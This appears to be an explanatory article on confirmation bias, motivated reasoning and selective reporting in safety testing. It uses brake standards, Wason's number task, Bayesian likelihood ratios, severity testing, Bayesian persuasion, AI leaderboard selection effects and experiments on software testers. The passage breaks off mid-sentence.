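# Confirmation bias and the pressure to pass in safety testing

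## What a safety test is, and what it means for a tester to be biased

A safety test is a procedure whose result people use to decide whether a system, such as a car brake, a drug, a fire door or an AI model, is safe enough to approve, release or keep in use. Testing gives regulators, makers and buyers a chance to find dangerous faults before anyone gets hurt. But testers are seldom neutral. An engineer who has spent two years on a brake expects it to work, and her employer earns nothing from it until it passes. Her expectation can lead to what psychologists call confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes.

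### One test, from plan to report

Brake testing is a simple example. The American rules for cars and light trucks are in *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. In one of the road tests, a driver takes the car a little above 100 km/h, shifts to neutral, lets the speed fall to 100 and then stops in the shortest distance he can. He does this six times, and the limit for the stopping distance is 70 metres.

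Before any of that comes the test plan, the document that says what the testers will test, how, how often, and by what criterion they will judge it. Here regulators wrote most of it. The driver makes the stops with the car fully loaded and again with it nearly empty, in air between 0 and 40 °C, on a high-grip road that slopes no more than 1 percent in the direction of travel. Nobody may prepare the brakes specially unless every car on sale gets the same preparation. The plan also contains the pass criterion, the rule that says which results count as a pass. Only one stop out of six has to be within 70 metres, so a car that stops once in 69 metres and five times in 75 complies. This is probably reasonable, since drivers vary as well as brakes and the regulators want to know what the brakes can do. But the same car would fail if every stop had to be within 70 metres, so whoever writes the criterion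 partly decides the result before testing starts.

Running the test also involves choices. The driver decides how quickly to press the brake pedal, and somebody decides whether a stop was valid, which requires that the wheels lock for no more than a tenth of a second and the car stay in its lane. The regulators anticipated this problem in a related test, which checks the order in which the wheels lock. Testers may make up to six runs to get three valid ones, and only the first three valid runs count, so they can't keep going until they get three favourable results.

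Then someone has to interpret the numbers. If the best stop is 70.4 metres and the driver is sure he was slow on the pedal, they have to decide whether the brake is weak or the stop was poor. Kaptchuk (2003), in *Effect of interpretive bias on research evidence*, warned doctors that reading data always involves subjective judgement, which can introduce bias. The last step is reporting. For the car with five long stops, "complies" and a list of the six distances are both truthful reports, but a buyer would draw different conclusions from them.

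Bias at any of the four stages can lead to a false pass, a pass given to a system that is in fact unsafe.

### Why one failure outweighs many passes

The claim "This car stops within 70 metres in ordinary use" covers a huge number of situations, including wet hills and worn tyres. One genuine failure refutes it, but a thousand passes leave open any conditions the testers didn't try. Klayman and Ha (1987) explain in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that a single result can disprove a general rule, but no favourable result can prove it unless there are few enough cases to check them all.

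The brake criterion, by contrast, only tests whether the car can stop within 70 metres. One success proves that it can, even if five other attempts fail. This is useful to establish, but a driver on a wet hill needs to know how reliably the car stops.

People rarely agree that a failure was genuine. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, notes that a resourceful theorist can usually blame an unwelcome result on some side assumption, often with justification. In a brake test, a tester can always blame the sensor, the driver or the road. A claim that a system is "safe enough" may also allow for a small rate of failure, in which case one failure is strong evidence against the claim but doesn't quite refute it. Passes are evidence too, but their strength depends on how often an unsafe system would have passed the same test.

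### Wason's three numbers

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) reports an experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason tested whether people look for results that would prove them wrong. He told 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover it. Each student wrote down three numbers at a time, with her reason for choosing them, and Wason told her whether they fitted. She could try as many triples as she liked, and announced the rule once she felt highly confident. If she was wrong, he told her so and she continued until she found the rule, gave up or ran past 45 minutes.

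The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Almost nobody thinks of that first, because 2, 4, 6 suggests something much more specific.

One 19-year-old began with 8, 10, 12, then tried 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four fitted the rule, and she announced that each number was two more than the last, which was wrong. She then tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99, and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two, which was also wrong. Her next two announcements were wrong too, and both described equal steps in different words. She then tried 1, 4, 9 and found the rule after 17 minutes.

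Her first four triples could not have shown whether her guess was right, because any three numbers that go up by two also go up, and Wason would have answered yes either way. She needed a triple that didn't fit her guess but still got a yes, such as 2, 4, 7. A no to 6, 4, 2 would not have ruled out "goes up by two", because that triple doesn't fit her guess either.

Six of the 29 students announced the right rule the first time. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced anything. Of the 22 whose first announcement was wrong, 15 had tried no triples that conflicted with the reasons they had written down. They had also stopped sooner, after an average of 3.7 triples, compared with 8 for the students who were right the first time.

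The set-up may explain some of this. Wason had asked the students to use as few triples as they could, and a wrong announcement had little consequence, so a student might reasonably have announced a rule just to check it. Wason considered this and thought it unlikely. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a long review of the field, recounts Wetherick's 1962 objection that you can't tell from a triple alone what the student meant by it. Someone who writes 3, 5, 7 may be looking for support for "goes up by two" or trying to rule out "even numbers". The students' written reasons help, but they don't settle the question entirely.

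The students' behavior after their first wrong announcement seems most relevant to safety testing. Of the thirteen who made only one wrong announcement, ten got the rule right on their next attempt. They were able to look for counterexamples once someone had told them they were wrong. Wason remarked that real life offers no authority to do that. A tester who has signed off a bad brake, for example, may not find out until there is a crash.

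### When testing for a yes makes sense

Psychologists came to treat the 2-4-6 result as a standard case of confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha thought that this confused bias with a positive test strategy. The students followed such a strategy: they tried cases where their guess predicted a yes. The same strategy can also start with cases already known to have some property and check whether the supposed cause is present. Whether the strategy is a mistake depends on how the guess and the truth overlap.

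The student guesses that the rule is "goes up by two". We can draw one circle around all the triples that fit this guess and another around all the triples that fit the real rule.

| The real rule | How the circles lie | Can a triple that goes up by two expose the error? | Can any other triple expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | Guess inside truth | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 fits |
| Three even numbers | Partial overlap | Yes: 1, 3, 5 does not fit | Yes: 4, 6, 2 fits |
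| Consecutive even numbers | Truth inside guess | Yes: 1, 3, 5 does not fit | No |
| Goes up by two | Same circle | There is no error | There is no error |

Wason's task used the arrangement in the top row, the only one of these in which positive tests can never expose a wrong guess. If his rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student whose guess was broader than the rule could not have discovered her mistake by trying only triples that didn't fit her guess.

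Outside the laboratory nobody knows which row they are in, but they may know roughly how common the thing they want to predict is. Suppose 100 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's rule of thumb also picks out 100 people, 60 of them correctly. The rule wrongly flags 40 people and misses 40 who have the disease. Because the flagged group is smaller, checking someone in it exposes a mistake 40 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent for one of the 900 others. In general, if a share *p* of all cases has the property and the guess picks out the same share, a positive test is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely as a negative one to show that the guess is wrong. Positive tests are therefore more likely to expose a mistake whenever *p* is less than one half. Klayman and Ha argue that most things people investigate are rare in this sense, which would explain why the habit of positive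 testing is so common and usually does little harm.

A claim that a car is safe in all ordinary use belongs in the third row of the table. If the claim is false, it is too broad, and positive tests can expose it. Every test of the claim is a positive test, because the claim covers every condition of ordinary use. Whether the tests expose a false claim therefore depends on which conditions the testers pick. If they test only on level, grippy roads in mild weather, and the brakes always work in those conditions, more tests of the same kind won't reveal a failure elsewhere. The student who tried 14, 16, 18 had the same problem. Klayman and Ha make the general point that it is important to test the cases most likely to prove you wrong, which may or may not be the cases where you predict a no.

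Failures are also rare, which can help the tester. Suppose the brakes fail in 20 of 1,000 combinations of load, speed, road and weather. A tester who picks combinations at random finds a failure about once in 50 tests. Another tester guesses that the brakes fail when hot and overloaded, and lists 20 combinations that fit this guess. If the brakes fail in half of them, she finds a failure about once in two tests. She is also using a positive test strategy, but on a guess about when the brakes fail.

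Some experiments support turning the question round in this way. Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's task in which Tweney and colleagues labelled triples "DAX" or "MED" instead of "fits" or "does not fit". Triples that fit Wason's original rule were DAX, and all others were MED. People ran even fewer negative tests than usual, yet they did much better, because they now had two rules to find and ran positive tests on both. It may also matter who came up with the hypothesis. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), undergraduates consistently tried to disconfirm a hypothesis when they only had to assess it, but switched to another strategy when they also had to come up with it. That's a reason to have a system tested by someone who did not design it, although students solving number puzzles are in a very different situation from engineers facing a launch date.

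### Expectation, desire, yielding and fraud

The people discussed so far, such as Wason's students, had no stake in whether the rule was "goes up by two" or something else. Real testers often have a stake in the result, and "bias" can then mean several quite different things.

A tester might run six stops that all come out slightly long, the best at 71 metres. She has seen ten cars of this model pass, so she concludes that the speed sensor has drifted, recalibrates it and repeats the test. If the best stop had been 69 metres, she would not have thought about the sensor. Her expectation has influenced which result she questions, and this is confirmation bias in the strict sense. Nickerson uses the term only for selectivity that people are not aware of, and stresses that it occurs even in people who don't care what the answer is. MacCoun calls this a "cold" bias, one that persists even while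 the person is trying to be accurate.

If she also gets a bonus that depends on the launch, the faulty sensor becomes a more attractive idea, and she goes looking for signs of it. This is motivated reasoning (MacCoun calls it "hot"), in which people are steered by the conclusion they want rather than the one they expect. He reports an experiment by Ditto and Lopez in which students took a medical test for a supposedly dangerous enzyme that the researchers had made up. Those who got the bad result were more than twice as likely to test themselves again. But on the evidence MacCoun reviews, people cannot simply believe what suits them; they need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. The tester could easily justify blaming an old sensor for a stop of 71 metres, but she would struggle to explain away a stop of 95 metres.

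Yielding to pressure differs from bias because the tester judges the result soundly but doesn't act on her judgement. She reads 71 metres, believes it and thinks the brakes need more work, but signs off on them because her manager says the launch cannot wait.

She could also just type 69, which would be fraud. MacCoun defines fraud as the deliberate fabrication, concealment or distortion of evidence. He adds that scarce funding and other institutional pressures can blur the line between fraud and milder kinds of bias. For example, a tester who signs against her own judgement will have to record a reason for the retest that she doesn't believe. He also describes advocacy, which means selecting and stressing favourable evidence without inventing or hiding any. Advocacy is respectable in a courtroom, where everyone knows the roles and an opponent responds. A manufacturer's argument for its own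 product is often advocacy too, and this becomes a problem when readers take it for a neutral finding.

These distinctions matter because a remedy for one problem can be useless against another. Changing what the tester sees or considers helps against expectation. MacCoun cites an experiment by Lord and colleagues in which people stopped favouring studies that agreed with them once they were told to ask how they would have rated the same study with the opposite result. Telling people to be unbiased had no such effect. Blinding, which means keeping testers from knowing which result is expected or wanted, should help for the same reason. It does not help a tester who already knows that the brakes are bad and is afraid of her manager. She needs a job that does not depend on him, or somebody else to report to. Dealing with fraud takes people who can inspect the raw data and impose penalties,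 and training in good reasoning would not help. The obvious remedies for desire are to remove the tester's stake in the result or to leave less room for excuses, for instance by deciding before the first stop what counts as a sensor fault.

MacCoun cautions that no technique for reducing bias works for every bias, and that researchers were still trying to understand why some help with certain biases and not others. He also accepts that it is very hard to show, even in an experiment, whether a bias came from what someone expected or what they wanted. It must be harder still outside the laboratory, because the tester who had just seen ten good cars and the tester who stood to get a bonus would both write "sensor recalibrated, test repeated, pass", and so might the one who gave in to her manager.

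## How much a passed test should change belief

A buyer who reads "sensor recalibrated, test repeated, pass" can't tell which kind of tester wrote it, but she may still be able to work out how much the pass should change her belief that the brakes are safe. That depends on how often this tester passes safe brakes and how often the tester passes unsafe ones, and bias mostly raises the rate for unsafe brakes.

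### The likelihood ratio of a pass

Bayes' rule says how to combine these two numbers with what the buyer believed beforehand. It is simplest with odds. Someone who thinks the brakes are as likely to be safe as unsafe has odds of 1 to 1, and someone who is 75 percent sure of them has odds of 3 to 1. For a test, the rule is:

odds of "safe" after a pass = odds of "safe" before × P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe)

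Here P(pass | safe) is the probability that a system passes if it is safe. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times as likely a safe system is to pass as an unsafe one. If the ratio is 1, a pass should not change belief about whether the system is safe.

Suppose an unbiased tester passes 95 percent of safe brakes and 10 percent of unsafe ones. A pass is then 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 times as likely for safe brakes as for unsafe ones, so a buyer who started at even odds should now be about 90 percent sure the brakes are safe. A biased tester, who looks for a faulty sensor whenever a stop is too long, passes 98 percent of safe brakes and 60 percent of unsafe ones. Her ratio is 0.98/0.60, or about 1.6, so the same buyer should be only about 62 percent sure.

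A fail from the biased tester is still strong evidence. She fails 40 percent of unsafe brakes and 2 percent of safe ones, so a fail is 20 times more probable if the brakes are unsafe. The sound tester's ratio is slightly lower, at 18 (0.90/0.05). This makes sense because a tester who wants excuses to pass the brakes but still fails them has probably found a fault she couldn't explain away.

| Belief in safety before | After a pass from the sound tester | After a pass from the biased tester | After a fail from the biased tester |
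|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 15% | 1% |
| 50% | 90% | 62% | 5% |
| 90% | 99% | 94% | 31% |

The bottom row shows how a nearly worthless test can look useful. The buyer is 94 percent sure after the test but was already 90 percent sure before it.

Statisticians often call the likelihood ratio a Bayes factor. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) gives a conventional scale on which a Bayes factor of 1 to 3 is "anecdotal" evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate and 10 to 30 is strong. On this scale, the biased tester's passes are anecdotal evidence and her fails strong evidence.

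### Repeating the test until it passes

Now suppose the sound tester may repeat a failed test, up to five tries in all, and reports only that the brakes passed. Unsafe brakes have a 10 percent chance of passing each time, so they fail all five tries with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59 and pass 41 percent of the time. Safe brakes almost always pass. Although no single run was biased and the reported pass did happen, the likelihood ratio drops from 9.5 to about 2.4. The buyer who started at even odds should now be 71 percent sure that the brakes are safe, instead of 90 percent.

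Most of the damage comes from leaving out the failures. If the report includes both a first failure and a later pass, the buyer can use both results. Safe brakes produce that sequence with probability 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and unsafe brakes with probability 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. Her belief that the brakes are safe should therefore fall from 50 percent to about 35 percent, even though the last test was a pass.

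The 41 percent figure depends on the tries being independent. If unsafe brakes pass only because the road is unusually grippy, and the tester uses the same road every time, all five tries will probably give the same result and the chance of a false pass stays near 10 percent. If she changes something after each failure until the result improves, the chance could be well above 41 percent.

Regulators sometimes allow repeats on purpose. The American brake standard requires a car to stop within 70 metres on at least one of six attempts, so a car that manages this on one stop in ten passes 47 percent of the time. A buyer who knows the rule can take that into account when judging a pass.

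### Reporting the best of several results

Picking the best result has a similar effect on a measured score. Suppose a car's stopping distances follow a bell curve with an average of 71 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre. A single stop meets a 70-metre limit about 16 percent of the time. But the best of five stops averages 69.8 metres, so a maker who reports only the best will usually report a pass.

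The best of several independent results tends to overstate the true average, and the first few extra tries cause most of the overstatement. The excess averages 0.56 standard deviations for the best of 2 results, 1.16 for 5, 1.54 for 10 and 2.0 for 27.

Some of the best figures on selective reporting come from rankings of AI models, which measure ability more than safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by comparing them head to head. The site let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only one score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real site showed that a company could gain an advantage even by submitting identical models. Yang and Chen (2026) say in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that Meta tested 27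 versions of Llama 4 before one release, then released the best.

Versions of the same model make many of the same mistakes, so testing 27 of them inflates the best score less than testing 27 unrelated models would. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.56, 27 versions add about 1.3 standard deviations instead of 2. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related versions call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. Outsiders can't see how alike they are, and even insiders could easily use the wrong figure. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained, the correlation was 0.90 across the pooled test questions, but 0.46 for the averaged score that a ranking would use. The smallest set of questions contributed most of the random error in that average, and the models agreed less on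 it.

The top score on a test can be too high even when nobody hides anything, because whoever comes first has probably had some luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this inflation for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of the current leaders' scores. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

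### When nothing has gone wrong

Many safety tests count failures instead of measuring a distance, and often the count is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons, some of whom claimed to have had no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations. A complication that hasn't happened yet may still happen. The paper recommends a formula by the statistician Hanley, usually known as the rule of three. If a complication has occurred in none of *n* patients, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n* when *n* is above 30.

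The derivation is short. If brakes fail with probability *p* at each stop, independently, they get through *n* stops without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less probable a clean record becomes. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that probability has dropped to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 clean stops, the limit is 1 percent. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million clean stops.

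This only works if the tester draws the stops from the mix of conditions the claim covers. Suppose a tenth of real stops happen on wet hills, and the brakes fail in a fifth of those. They then fail in at least 2 percent of all stops, yet 300 clean stops on a dry, level road would suggest a failure rate of at most 1 percent. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes the same point about AI models. If a model answers 60 percent of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set, it will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but it may not do as well on real tasks, which don't come from the set.

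The rule also assumes that the tester records every failure. A tester who explains away 60 percent of them has a 0.4*p* chance of recording a failure at each stop, which raises the limit to 7.5/*n*. Her 300 stops without a recorded failure can't rule out a failure rate of 2.5 percent.

The limit is a cautious figure, and using it as an estimate can overstate the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the caution builds up when people combine limits. Suppose ten brake parts each have 300 clean tests. Adding the ten limits gives a 10 percent chance that some part fails. But if the failure rates really added up to 10 percent, the testers would almost certainly have seen failures in the 3,000 tests. Pooling the results puts the limit for the whole set at about 1 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should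 use everything they know about the risk to form a belief before testing, update it with the results, and carry the full range of uncertainty into the decision. That is better statistics, but it gives an interested party more to argue about, since someone has to choose the starting belief.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo's way of judging a passed test doesn't require a starting belief. In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Mayo and Spanos (2006) say that a claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with the claim and would very probably have agreed less well if the claim were false. For example, a high mark in a hard exam is good evidence that a student knows the material, because a student who didn't would hardly ever get one.

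For a test that ends in "pass" or "fail", the second condition requires a low false-pass rate. The sound tester would have exposed unsafe brakes 90 percent of the time, the biased tester 40 percent, and the tester with five tries 59 percent. Only the sound tester's test comes close to being severe. By the rule of three, 300 clean stops are a severe test of the claim that the brakes fail less than 1 percent of the time, since a higher rate would have had at least a 95 percent chance of producing a failure. The same 300 stops are a poor test of the claim that the brakes fail less than once in 1,000 stops, because at that rate the chance of a failure was only 26 percent.

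Mayo and Spanos illustrate this mistake with a hypothetical "Ms Rosy", who wants to know whether the average concentration of lead in people's blood is above 12 units. She takes 100 samples, and her test reports an excess only if their average is above 12.4. The average is 12.3, so she concludes that any excess is at most 0.1. But if the true average were 12.1, the samples would average more than 12.3 only 16 percent of the time, so her claim has barely been tested. The same result is excellent evidence that the true average is no more than 13. Mayo and Spanos note that Jerzy Neyman, who helped invent this kind of test, had the same worry. In the 1950s he called it "a little rash" to treat a test's failure to find a problem as confirmation that there was none, and wanted to know first how likely the test was to find a problem if there was one.

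A test with poor severity usually has a poor likelihood ratio too, but the two measures can differ because severity doesn't account for how often safe brakes would pass. For example, a very harsh test might pass 1 percent of unsafe brakes and 2 percent of safe ones. A pass looks severe because the test would have exposed unsafe brakes 99 percent of the time. But the likelihood ratio is only 2, which raises a buyer's confidence that the brakes are safe from 50 percent to 67 percent.

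It also leaves out what anyone believed beforehand. If only one brake design in ten is safe, one that passes the sound tester's test is about as likely as not to be safe. Mayo and Spanos would say the test has probed the claim well, which they distinguish from making it probable. A buyer deciding whether to drive the car probably cares more about the probability. But a maker and a regulator might agree on how often the test catches unsafe brakes even if they never agree on a starting belief.

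The two accounts also disagree about whether a tester's intentions matter. Suppose a tester had permission for five tries, but the brakes passed on the first and the tester truthfully says so. A Bayesian uses the ratio of 9.5, because what the tester would have done after a failure doesn't change what happened. Van Dongen and colleagues accept that the Bayes factor ignores the stopping rule (the rule for when testing ends and whether a failed test may be repeated), and that Mayo counts this against it. She judges the whole procedure, which would have passed 41 percent of unsafe brakes. The Bayesian seems to be right as long as the reader can be sure that the brakes passed on the first try. Readers often can't be sure, and then the number of tries allowed is useful evidence about how many the tester made.

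Van Dongen and colleagues have a different objection to severity, based on one of Mayo's own examples. A plant leaks cooling water into a river, and 153 °F would be an emergency. The samples average 152, with a standard error of 1 degree. The severity of the claim "the water is above 153" is only 0.16, whether the normal temperature is 150 or 100. They think this is absurd, because somebody should obviously act if the water is normally at 100. A defender of severity could reply that people should act on much weaker evidence than they need to accept a claim. Still, the example shows that a severity figure alone isn't enough to decide what to do. Severity also has a technical problem. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that it does not converge as the sample grows unless the threshold for accepting a claim changes with the sample size.

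Van Dongen and colleagues prefer to build severity into a test's design by asking beforehand whether the test is likely to produce strong evidence one way or the other, though its designer may not want that.

### When the maker designs the test

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how far someone can influence a decision by choosing which test to run, if he has to report the result honestly. In their example, a prosecutor designs an investigation to persuade a judge. We can replace the prosecutor with a brake maker and the judge with a regulator. Both believe that 30 percent of new brake designs are safe, and the regulator approves a design if she is at least 50 percent sure it is safe. She knows exactly how the test works and that the maker only wants approval.

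A regulator knows that 30 of every 100 designs are safe, and she approves a design only if it is at least 50 percent likely to be safe. She would approve nothing without a test and only the 30 safe designs with a perfect one. The maker gets the most approvals from a test that passes every safe design and three sevenths of the unsafe ones. Then 30 safe and 30 unsafe designs pass, so a design that passes has a 50 percent chance of being safe, which is just enough for approval. The regulator approves 60 designs although she knows that 70 are unsafe, and nobody has lied to her or tricked her.

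The test also doesn't make her right more often. If she rejected every design, she would be right 70 times out of 100. With the maker's test, she is right about the 30 safe designs she approves and the 40 unsafe ones she rejects, which is still 70. A perfect test would have made her right every time, but the maker has no reason to provide more information than it needs to get approval.

The regulator can get a better test by requiring more certainty. If she approves only when she is 90 percent sure a design is safe, the maker's best test passes every safe design and one unsafe design in 21, and she approves about 33 designs out of 100. In this model, the maker's approval rate is the starting belief divided by the belief the regulator requires. The higher standard works only if she sticks to it, and a maker who thinks she will settle for 50 percent will still offer the lenient test.

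Honest reporting is a big assumption, but Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that it is reasonable where the law requires disclosure or outsiders can check the results. For example, companies have to submit the design of a drug trial to the American regulator in advance, and departing from it makes the trial invalid. They also prove that no other arrangement for communicating with the regulator would gain the maker more, so 60 percent is the most he can achieve against a rational regulator.

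But Kamenica (2019) stresses that the theory applies to people who understand how the information was produced. A regulator who mistook the lenient test for the sound one, which has a ratio of 9.5, would be 80 percent sure after a pass instead of 50 percent. The maker could then design a test that passes everything, and the 60 percent limit would no longer apply.

### Correcting for the bias

A reader who knows a tester's false-pass rate can correct for it. She uses 1.6 instead of 9.5, so she learns less than she would from a sound test, but she isn't misled. The rate is hard to find out because somebody has to check systems that the tester has already passed, as researchers did with audited plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. A reader can more easily find out how many tries the tester had if the test plan contains a stopping rule.

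For a single pass, a rough idea of the bias may be enough. If the buyer thinks the tester is equally likely to be the sound one or the biased one, she can average their pass rates. The ratio becomes 0.965/0.35, or about 2.8, so she should be 73 percent sure. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a related situation, in which a central bank either issues its official report or says whatever a political leader wants, and a firm can't tell which. If the maker dictated one brake report in five this way, and the sound tester wrote the rest, a pass would leave the buyer 77 percent sure.

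If a buyer can't estimate the bias, she can calculate how much bias would overturn her conclusion. Yang and Chen do this for hidden tries by calculating how many versions a company could have tested before its lead stopped being good evidence. A buyer who wants to be 80 percent sure of the brakes can do something similar with the repeated tests described above. She would be 84 percent sure if there were two hidden tries and 79 percent sure if there were three, so she only has to decide whether the tester might have had a third. Yang and Chen also examined 394 claims on one AI leaderboard that a model was better than the next one down, and found that 391 lacked statistical support even if there had been no hidden tries.

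Repeated passes from the same source add less evidence than independent passes would. Three independent passes from the sound tester would have a combined ratio of 9.5³, or 857. If there is a 1 percent chance that her equipment is broken in a way that passes everything, the ratio for three passes is only 78. It peaks at about 81 after four passes and then falls, because the sound test occasionally fails even safe brakes, so a long perfect record increasingly suggests that the equipment is broken.

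Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found this pattern in police line-ups. They used experiments in which witnesses picked a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time, and assumed witnesses would pick an innocent one 13 percent of the time. A court that starts from even odds can never become 95 percent sure of guilt, however many witnesses agree, if 1 percent of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90 percent of the time whether or not he is guilty. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with an ancient Jewish law under which judges who unanimously found a defendant guilty of a capital crime had to acquit him.

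The fall in belief depends on a sound test being noisy, so that it sometimes fails safe brakes. If safe brakes passed a sound test every time, a perfect record would not be suspicious, and belief would level off. In either case, the buyer would do better to get a second tester with different equipment than a fifth pass from the first.

It can be hard to put any limit on the false-pass rate in tests of AI models. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5 percent of a set of software weaknesses. Other researchers gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them within several attempts. Anyone who had taken the first result as a sign that the model was harmless would have been badly wrong, and could not have known it from that result. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that failing to find a dangerous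 ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it.

A reader can also learn from the tests a maker didn't submit. Psychologists have found that weak evidence for a claim sometimes makes people less convinced of it, and have generally treated this as an error. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) proves that it can be correct reasoning. In its model, researchers can run strong or weak experiments, and one more weak success can make the claim less probable. Roughly, many weak successes suggest that there was plenty of interest in the question, which makes it odd that nobody has a strong success. A buyer might reason the same way about a brake maker who sends her ten reports from a dry, level road but could easily have paid for tests on wet hills.

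## Choosing tests the system is likely to pass

A brake maker who sends ten test reports from a dry, level road may not have avoided wet hills on purpose. His engineers probably worked from a specification, the document that sets out what the system should do, and wrote a test for each statement in it. If the specification left out wet hills, the test plan did too. Unsafe brakes will then pass too often, even if every test is fair and every result is reported honestly. Most experiments on this problem come from software testing, where researchers can compare the tests people write with the ones they could have written.

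### From specification to test plan

Suppose an emergency service uses a form with a field for the caller's telephone number. The specification reads: "The field accepts up to 15 digits. It does not accept letters." A tester can derive the first four tests below from this without much thought. For the other four, she has to think about how people use telephone numbers.

| Test | Expected result | Source of the expected result |
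|---|---|---|
| Enter 0401234567 | Accepted | Specification |
| Enter 15 digits | Accepted | Specification |
| Enter 16 digits | Rejected | Specification |
| Enter "CALL ME" | Rejected | Specification |
| Enter +358401234567 | Probably accepted | Foreign callers need the plus sign |
| Paste a number that contains spaces | Unclear | Somebody has to decide |
| Leave the field empty | Unclear | Somebody has to decide |
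| Save 0401234567 and reopen the form | The first zero is still there | Common sense |

A program could pass the first four tests and fail all the others. The tester could truthfully report that she had tested every requirement and found no faults, even though a dispatcher might be unable to call a tourist back.

The last four tests are also more trouble, because the tester may have to ask someone what the right result is, and the answer may mean changing the design. Whatever her reason for leaving them out, she can say "I tested everything in the specification", which is the kind of respectable justification that MacCoun describes.

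Researchers usually call tests of the first kind positive and those of the second negative, but they define them differently. Some count "CALL ME" as negative because the input is invalid, while others count it as positive because the specification mentions letters. The second definition is more useful for studying omissions, because a tester who only follows the specification will try letters anyway. Because the definitions differ, percentages from different experiments are often not comparable.

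### What testers do

*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments on functional testing, in which people judge a program by what it does without looking at its code. Participants varied in expertise, with senior and graduate computing students standing in for advanced testers. Participants tended to test only the functions that the specification described. This tendency was somewhat weaker among more expert testers. A more complete specification also seemed to reduce it, but only in one experiment.

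The same group then varied whether the program contained errors. *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994) found the bias in every condition, and errors sometimes made it worse. This is a little surprising, because most of Wason's students started looking for counterexamples once they learned they were wrong. In a second study, people talked aloud while they tested, and their comments supported the idea that testers get their hypotheses from the specification. That would explain why a fuller specification helps, since it turns some of the missing tests into tests of written requirements.

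*The effects of confirmation bias and time pressure in software testing* (Salman, 2019) describes an experiment that measured how strongly testers favour the specification. Forty-two master's students at the University of Oulu in Finland designed tests for MusicFone, an app that recommends musicians, lists their concerts and plans a trip to see them. Half had 30 minutes and the rest had 60. They worked on paper from a specification and a picture of the screen, without running the app.

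The students produced 371 usable tests, most of them taken from the specification. The effect size was about 0.6, where 0.5 counts as large. Some students went beyond the specification. One checked that the app could connect to the website that supplied its music data, and another checked what happened to the trip plan if the user moved. But few tests were of this kind, although the teachers had encouraged them in every lecture.

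More than 80 percent of these students had tested software for less than six months. They also never had the satisfaction of finding a fault, which might have encouraged them to look for more. Professionals might do better, but some evidence suggests that experience alone doesn't help. Calikli and Bener (2010), in *Empirical analyses of the factors affecting confirmation bias*, gave 36 employees of a large European telecommunications company and 28 graduate students Wason's number task and a set of card puzzles. In the standard puzzle, the cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and people choose which to turn over to check the rule "every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other". The right choice is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but many people choose D and 3.

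People with stronger reasoning skills showed less bias on these tasks, whatever their experience. *Confirmation Bias in Software Development and Testing* (Calikli, Arslan and Bener, 2010) reached the same conclusion with 88 people, some from three smaller companies. Teasley and colleagues found that expertise helped, which seems to conflict with these results. But their experts were more advanced students, who may simply have reasoned better, and the researchers looked at the tests people wrote instead of at puzzles.

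Calikli and Bener also found that code tended to have more defects when its developers and testers showed more bias. This correlation is consistent with bias letting faults through, but people who are good at logic puzzles may also write better code for other reasons. The card puzzle is also an imperfect measure of bias, because someone might choose D and 3 only because the rule mentions them. The researchers used negated versions of the rule to detect this.

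### How many tests should go beyond the specification?

Calling a set of tests biased requires some idea of what an unbiased set would look like, and there is no agreed standard. The Oulu researchers listed 18 possible tests that followed the specification and 50 that went beyond it. They then scored each student as follows:

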